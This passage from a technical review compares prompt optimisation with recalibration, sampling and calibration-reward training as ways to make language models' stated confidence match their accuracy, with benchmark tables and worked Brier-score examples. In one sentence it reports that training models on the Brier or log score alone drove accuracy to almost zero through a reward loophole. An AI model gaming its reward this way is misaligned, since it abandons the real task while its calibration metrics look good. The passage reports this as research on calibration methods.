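| Ordering, 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 51.5 |
| Swaps, 5 objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 60.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| Swaps, 7 objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 64.1 |

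On the ordering puzzles, TextGrad's prompts did worse than a plain instruction to think step by step. TextReg's prompts beat that instruction, but by only about 2 points. Its gain on the swap puzzles was about 12 points, though TextGrad came within a point of TextReg on the seven-object version when allowed more calls.

The results over time fit the explanation. Over 12 rounds, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351, while accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8% (an average over two of the models). TextReg's prompts reached 160 tokens and 47.0% accuracy. Length alone doesn't explain the differences in accuracy, because REVOLVE, an optimiser that tracks how the model's replies change between rounds, ended with shorter prompts than TextReg (131 tokens) but lower accuracy (43.9%).

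On new three-object puzzles, however, TextReg's prompts were about 2 points less accurate than TextGrad's, so someone who looked only at the original benchmark would have chosen TextGrad. All these results are for accuracy, and the main tests used models of up to about 8 billion parameters.

### When the confidence numbers no longer fit

A prompt can keep its accuracy advantage on harder questions and still give badly calibrated confidence. Suppose a prompt teaches a model to state 70% on a benchmark where it is right 70% of the time. On harder questions, where it is right only 40% of the time, the Brier score is

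$$0.4 \times 0.3^2 + 0.6 \times 0.7^2 = 0.33$$

At 40% accuracy, a constant forecast of 40% would have a Brier score of 0.24. The optimised prompt scores 0.33 because the 30-point gap between its confidence and its accuracy adds 0.09, the square of 0.30. Lower scores are better, so the prompt does worse than an uninformative constant forecast of 50%, which would score 0.25.

A confidence scale based on evidence can adapt better to a different mix of questions. Suppose the model states 85% when it finds a clear source and 35% when it doesn't, and is right that often in each case. If 70% of questions have a clear source, its overall accuracy is 70%. If only 10% do, its accuracy and average confidence both fall to 40%. The model remains perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.22.

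This works only if the accuracy at each level stays the same. The model may also be wrong more often on harder questions when it has a clear source, and a different grader can change what counts as right, as with the 0.55 level in RPT's rubric. Confidence feedback doesn't always transfer either. REHEARSE's record of TruthfulQA answers worsened gpt-oss-20B's calibration on GSM8K.

### A different target model

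Companies often want to keep a prompt when they switch to a newer or cheaper model. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested how well this works. They optimised prompts for eight models on 559 chess puzzles and tested them on another 559. They then gave the best prompt from each of seven models, unchanged, to the other seven.

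Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a model that only chooses from a list of legal moves, raised accuracy on all seven other models by 0.18 to 3.10 points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% average of the best optimiser run directly on that model. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered accuracy on five of the other seven.

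These counts overstate how much is known about each pair. Many of the changes were small compared with the variation between runs, and the pairs share prompts and baselines. Lesort and colleagues also chose each source prompt by its score on the test puzzles. This inflates the gain on the model it was optimised for, and could slightly help the other models if the prompt happens to suit those puzzles.

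Changing the task also caused problems. In short games against the chess program Stockfish, optimised prompts did not significantly reduce the average severity of a model's mistakes. A prompt that improves puzzle solving doesn't necessarily improve play from an ordinary opening.

The chess study measured only accuracy, but Rasmussen and Qin offer a small test of both accuracy and confidence. They chose their prompts with BioMistral, then used them on two other Mistral models. The accuracy prompt was 6.3 points more accurate than the calibration prompt on BioMistral, but 2.4 points less accurate on Mistral Instruct. With summed scores, the calibration prompt's ECE rose from 0.117 on BioMistral to 0.270 on Mistral Instruct.

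Stated confidence may transfer less well than accuracy, because models start with different biases. RPT's limit of 85% suited the overconfident GPT-4.1 but could harm an underconfident model like Claude Opus 4.6.

Providers can update a model even if the user doesn't switch to a new one, so prompts need rechecking after each update. Mitra and Mahmud cite an earlier study of toxicity detection in which 10.9% of individual predictions got worse after such updates.

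### What reduces the problem

Simplifying prompts during the search probably helps. Peng and colleagues optimised prompts on GSM8K with and without their simplification step and averaged six runs of each:

| Accuracy (%) | Without simplification | With simplification |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.3 | 94.0 |
| BigGSM (longer calculations) | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 67.9 | 70.5 |
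| Object counting | 81.0 | 87.2 |

All four results improved, with the largest gain on object counting, the task least like the original. But accuracy on object counting varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 9 to 14 points in similar experiments. With six runs of each version, even a 6-point difference could be due to chance.

More optimisation questions also seem to help. When Peng and colleagues doubled the number from 50 to 100, average accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 5.3 points. The standard deviation on object counting fell from 13.9 points to 0.6, although three runs are too few to estimate it well.

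Deleting copied answers makes a prompt shorter and easier to check. Lumer and colleagues removed them from their winning prompt and kept only the general rules, such as putting the answer first and giving each claim its own citation. On 100 test tasks, this version gained 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt. The difference of 0.036 could be due to chance, so the copied answers may have contributed nothing, but the test was too small to show this.

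The kind of feedback may matter more than the length of the prompt. In the same study, the optimiser model normally received a separate report on each part of the reward, such as whether a link worked and whether the source supported the claim. Prompts written with these reports gained 0.075 on new topics, while prompts written with only one overall number lost 0.021. Each version had only two runs, but the result supports giving an optimiser model the accuracy at each level of confidence instead of the Brier score alone.

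Other precautions affect how reliable the measurement is:

- Keep related questions in the same set. Lumer and colleagues found a gain of 0.112 on new questions about the optimisation topics, compared with 0.079 on separate topics. A random split would probably have hidden this difference.
- Run the whole search several times. The test gain in their three runs ranged from 0.079 to 0.130, so one run gives only a rough idea of what the method can do.
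- Keep the seed prompt as a candidate. Mitra and Mahmud's program never returned to it after accepting a revision, and two of the 17 edited prompts it returned scored lower than the seed even on the development set.
- Use the test set once, after choosing the prompt.

### What a mathematical guarantee can cover

A *generalisation bound* is a guarantee, with a given probability, that a prompt's true error rate is no more than a certain amount above its measured one. For one prompt chosen before anyone looks at the test results, a standard bound is

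$$R(p) \le \hat{R}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $R(p)$ is the true error rate, $\hat{R}(p)$ is the measured one, $m$ is the number of questions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 500 questions and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is 4.8 percentage points. If someone uses the same test set to choose the best of ten prompts, $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(10/\delta)$ and the margin grows to 6.8 points.

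A prompt search can explore far more than ten possibilities, so a bound that uses the optimisation questions themselves has to allow for every prompt the search could have produced. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, do this by favouring prompts that a language model considers likely. In a simple form, the bound is

$$R(p) \le \hat{R}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(p) + \ln(m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

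Here $P(p)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text. Short, natural prompts have higher probabilities and therefore smaller margins. In experiments on detecting hate speech, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a log probability of −17.4, and a much longer prompt had a log probability of −83.3. With 160 examples and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives a margin of 28 points for the short prompt and 53 points for the long one.

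Madras and colleagues used a related formula and had the search minimise the bound instead of the error rate. Their best guarantee was an error rate of at most 46.8%, while the actual test error was 11.2%. This is too loose to be useful, but many earlier methods can't guarantee anything below 100% with so little data. The short prompt this search found made slightly fewer errors on the test set than the long prompt optimised for accuracy alone (11.2% against 14.1%). The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that short prompts generalise better.

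The Brier score for a single answer is also between 0 and 1, so the same kind of bound could apply to it. ECE is different because it isn't an average of scores for each answer.

All these bounds assume that the questions are sampled independently from the same source as future questions, and that the model stays the same. They account for selection noise, but not for harder questions or a new model, and leaked test questions invalidate the first bound. When the questions or the model change, the best check is to label some new answers. With 100 labelled answers, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 70% to 40%.

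## Prompt optimisation compared with rescaling, sampling and training

Someone who has labelled 600 questions to tune a prompt could instead use those labels to correct the model's stated confidence after each answer, or to train the model itself. Asking the model each question several times also gives a confidence estimate, and it needs no labels. Optimising a prompt is worth the effort only if it improves on what these alternatives achieve.

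### Recalibrating stated confidence

Recalibration changes only the reported confidence and leaves the prompt and the model unchanged. If 60% of answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 are correct on labelled questions, recalibration replaces 0.95 with 0.60. Three standard methods extend this to every confidence level.

*Platt scaling* converts a confidence $p$ to log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

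$$p' = \sigma\bigl(a + b\,\text{logit}(p)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $a$ shifts every confidence up or down, and $b$ spreads them out or pulls them together. The program usually picks the values that give the best log score on the labelled answers. Because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, the program first has to move any confidence of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inwards.

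*Temperature scaling* is the special case with $a = 0$ and $b = 1/T$. A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50% but never past it, so it can't correct 80% confidence in answers that are right 40% of the time. Temperature scaling is more commonly used on token probabilities than on stated confidences.

*Isotonic regression* requires only that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected one, and assumes no formula for the curve. It starts from the accuracy at each confidence level and merges neighbouring levels wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises.

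Here are all three, fitted to 300 invented answers of which half are right:

| Stated | Answers | Share right | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 60% | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 60 | 40% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 50% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The Brier score falls from 0.372 to 0.248 with temperature scaling, 0.238 with Platt scaling and 0.235 with isotonic regression. A constant forecast would score 0.25, only 0.002 worse than temperature scaling. Isotonic regression scores best partly because it was tested on the same answers it was fitted to. It can fit many parameters, so it overfits more easily than the other two methods when labels are scarce. With 300 labels, fitting Platt scaling's two parameters should add less than 0.002 to the Brier score on new questions of the same kind.

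In RPT's HotPotQA results, prompt optimisation raised accuracy, which recalibration can't do, but the optimised prompt still needed recalibrating. Platt scaling includes constant forecasts as a special case ($b = 0$), so fitting it on the development set should lower the optimised prompt's Brier score from 0.241 to about 0.216 or less. Recalibrating the seed prompt instead would guarantee only about 0.247, because its accuracy was lower.

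### Recalibration keeps the ranking

AUROC depends only on ranking. If $f$ is strictly increasing, then $f(p^{+}) > f(p^{-})$ exactly when $p^{+} > p^{-}$, and ties remain ties, so the correction leaves AUROC unchanged. In the example it is 0.61 before and after both temperature and Platt scaling. For $f$ to be strictly increasing, $b$ must be positive, and *DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) builds this condition into its version of the formula. Isotonic regression isn't strictly increasing. It merges the 0.90 and 0.80 levels, which were in the wrong order, and this raises AUROC slightly, to 0.62.

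None of the three can separate two answers that both have a stated confidence of 0.95, but a new prompt can, for instance by using an evidence-based scale like RPT's. This is the best argument for including confidence in a prompt search, but it needs evidence that AUROC rises.

Applying temperature scaling to the token probabilities of more than two options can change how questions rank by confidence, though not necessarily for the better. Suppose one question has two options at 50% each, and another has a leading option at 48% and three others at about 17%. A temperature of 0.5 leaves the first question's highest probability at 50% but raises the second's to 72%.

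Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that rescaling can leave much room for improvement. They trained two versions of each of four small models on MMLU-Pro, one with a reward for right answers and the other with a proper score on the probabilities of the answer options, and applied temperature scaling to both. With the best cut-off for a 20% error rate, the share of questions the models could answer was 12 to 38 percentage points higher for the versions trained with the proper score.

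### Confidence from repeated answers

The simplest sampling method takes confidence from agreement among repeated answers, as COM-BOM does. Xu and colleagues compared agreement among five samples with a single answer and its stated confidence on three sets of mathematics problems. These are their results for two 7-billion-parameter models:

| | | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, five | ECE, one answer | ECE, five | AUROC, one answer | AUROC, five |
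|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | GSM8K | 75.8% | 92.7% | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | SVAMP | 77.8% | 88.8% | 0.192 | 0.075 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| | GSM-Hard | 35.2% | 55.9% | 0.595 | 0.213 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | GSM8K | 52.6% | 54.2% | 0.451 | 0.065 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| | SVAMP | 66.5% | 59.1% | 0.321 | 0.197 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| | GSM-Hard | 18.5% | 23.6% | 0.768 | 0.173 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

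Accuracy also changed, and it fell for Mistral on SVAMP, so ECE alone is not a fair comparison. The constant-forecast test accounts for these changes in accuracy. In all six cases, the stated confidence had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast, and agreement had a better one. Few of the prompt-based results described earlier are as consistent.

Agreement assigns 100% confidence to a wrong answer if the model repeats it in all five samples. Five samples also give only a rough estimate. If the model gives its most common answer 60% of the time, the standard error of the measured share is about 22 percentage points. Labels can help here too. DirEAG collects five answers under SteerConf's cautious and confident prompts, learns from labelled questions how far to trust each prompt, and allows for all the answers being wrong. For Qwen2.5 on GSM-Hard, its Brier score was better than agreement's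 (0.160 against 0.213), but its accuracy was 11 points lower. On GSM8K, agreement had the better Brier score (0.049 against 0.074).

The main drawback of sampling is that every future question needs extra model calls. Ten rounds of prompt optimisation with 300 optimisation and 300 development questions take 6,000 calls to the target model, plus the critiques. Taking five samples per question adds four calls each time, so sampling passes 6,000 extra calls after 1,500 questions.

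### Training with a calibration reward

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotPotQA questions, using reinforcement learning with their combined reward for accuracy and calibration. They removed one of the two relevant passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that low confidence would often be justified.

Their experiment includes the nearest thing to a direct comparison between prompting and training. They took one model trained only for right answers and another trained with the calibration reward, and tested each with and without an instruction to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence:

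| Reward in training | Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Plain | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 92 |
| Right answers only | Uncertainty analysis | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 224 |
| Calibration added | Plain | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 113 |
| Calibration added | Uncertainty analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

The instruction lowered ECE by 0.03 and more than doubled the length of the reply, while the reward lowered ECE by 0.28 with hardly any extra length. Damani and colleagues wrote the instruction by hand and did not optimise it, however, so the result is only weak evidence of what a prompt search could have found.

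The table also overstates the advantage of training over recalibration. The model in the first row had an AUROC of 0.50 and evidently stated close to 100% almost every time. Replacing every stated confidence with 63% would have brought ECE close to zero and the Brier score to 0.233 without training. Training with the reward raised AUROC to 0.69 and brought the Brier score a further 0.02 below that. The average token probability of the first model's answers had an even higher AUROC, 0.72, but an ECE of 0.36. Platt scaling could have corrected most of that error, given access to the probabilities.

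Training had a clearer advantage on six other datasets, where there were no labels to recalibrate with. Average ECE was 0.46 for the model trained only on right answers, 0.39 with the instruction, and 0.21 with both the reward and the instruction. The token probabilities transferred worse, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.68 for the trained model's stated confidence.

### Which rewards work

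In July 2026, Tan and colleagues compared different rewards on three models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters. Rewarding only the Brier score or only the log score drove accuracy to almost zero, with an ECE of about 0.005, through the loophole described earlier. The reward from Damani and colleagues avoided this. For Qwen2.5 3B, the results were:

| | Accuracy, right answers only | Accuracy, Brier added | ECE, right answers only | ECE, Brier added | Brier score, Brier added | Constant forecast |
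|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 67.4% | 66.8% | 0.317 | 0.024 | 0.153 | 0.222 |
| DeepMath | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.569 | 0.047 | 0.224 | 0.241 |
| HotPotQA, passages removed | 42.0% | 41.7% | 0.551 | 0.064 | 0.204 | 0.243 |
| HotPotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 0.335 | 0.123 | 0.236 | 0.227 |

The last column is a separate calculation based on the accuracy with the Brier term. On BigMath the trained confidence is far better than a constant forecast, but on ordinary HotPotQA it is slightly worse. The HotPotQA training questions ranged from easy to hard and the test questions were all hard, which may explain why the model remained overconfident. Even after training on thousands of questions, calibration still needs to be checked on the questions that matter. Each run for this model took between 20 hours and three days on part of an H100, a high-end graphics processor.

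In their September 2026 study, Wang and colleagues also proposed CalibSFT, a stage of ordinary training before the reinforcement learning. It was meant to widen the narrow range of confidence that had limited their training. For each question, they sampled 50 answers from Qwen3-8B and replaced the confidence in each answer with a target. The target was the average of that answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of the 50 answers that were right. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, a right answer therefore has a target of 0.70 and a wrong one 0.20. They then picked equal numbers of examples for each target value so that the training covered the whole scale.

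They tested this with five kinds of calibration reward on 16 benchmarks. For the reward from Damani and colleagues, the averages were:

| | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other reasoning | AUROC, other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Calibration reward | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then calibration reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

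Without CalibSFT, AUROC did not improve during training, but it did improve on these benchmarks. The three most common confidence values made up 68% of replies to mathematics questions without CalibSFT and 21% with it. Average ECE and AUROC improved for all five rewards. The extra training took 9 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for the reinforcement learning, but collecting the 50 samples per question took another 147.

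### ConfTuner

ConfTuner is a much cheaper form of training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used only 2,000 HotPotQA questions and one answer to each, and training took four minutes on four GPUs. The method looks at the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to each confidence $i$ from 0 to 100 and minimises the expected Brier score:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\Bigl(y - \frac{i}{100}\Bigr)^2$$

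where $y$ is the outcome, as before. Every possible confidence contributes to the score, including those the model would almost never state, so the method does not have to wait for the model to try a low number. Over five datasets, average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for a Llama model, from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral. AUROC rose by between 0.07 and 0.16.

Li and colleagues also compared these models with a method that prompts three times for several guesses and averages the confidence. It hardly changed Llama's average ECE (0.276) and took ten times as long to answer. Its prompt was also written by hand rather than optimised.

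ConfTuner can help even when the target model's weights are unavailable. A Llama model trained to rate GPT-4o's answers had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.164 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. This requires running the Llama model on every question, but GPT-4o doesn't need a new prompt.

### When a prompt is the better choice

None of these studies tests an optimised prompt against recalibration, sampling or training on the same model and questions. Their figures can't be compared with RPT's or REHEARSE's to rank the methods, because the models, graders and accuracy levels all differ. A useful experiment would test the seed prompt and the optimised prompt, each with and without Platt scaling fitted on the same labels, and report accuracy, the Brier score and AUROC for all four conditions.

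The practical requirements are easier to compare:

| | Labelled answers | Token probabilities | Model weights | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised prompt | Hundreds | No | No | Longer prompt, often a longer reply |
| Platt or isotonic, on stated confidence | Hundreds | No | No | Almost none |
| Temperature scaling, on token probabilities | Hundreds | Yes | No | Almost none |
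| Agreement among samples | None | No | No | Several more answers |
| Training | Thousands | During training | Yes | Little or none |

A prompt works with a commercial model that returns only text, and it needs no training hardware. It can also raise accuracy, which recalibration can't. People can read and edit it, so someone who thinks RPT's limit of 0.55 for answers with several acceptable forms is too low can change that line. People can't tell from Platt scaling's two parameters why a correction is made, and a trained model's weights are even harder to inspect.

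An optimised prompt many times longer than the seed makes every call more expensive. It also needs rechecking whenever the model changes, because a prompt optimised for one model often works poorly on another. Recalibration needs rechecking too, but refitting its two parameters takes one run over a few hundred labelled answers, while a new prompt search takes thousands of calls.
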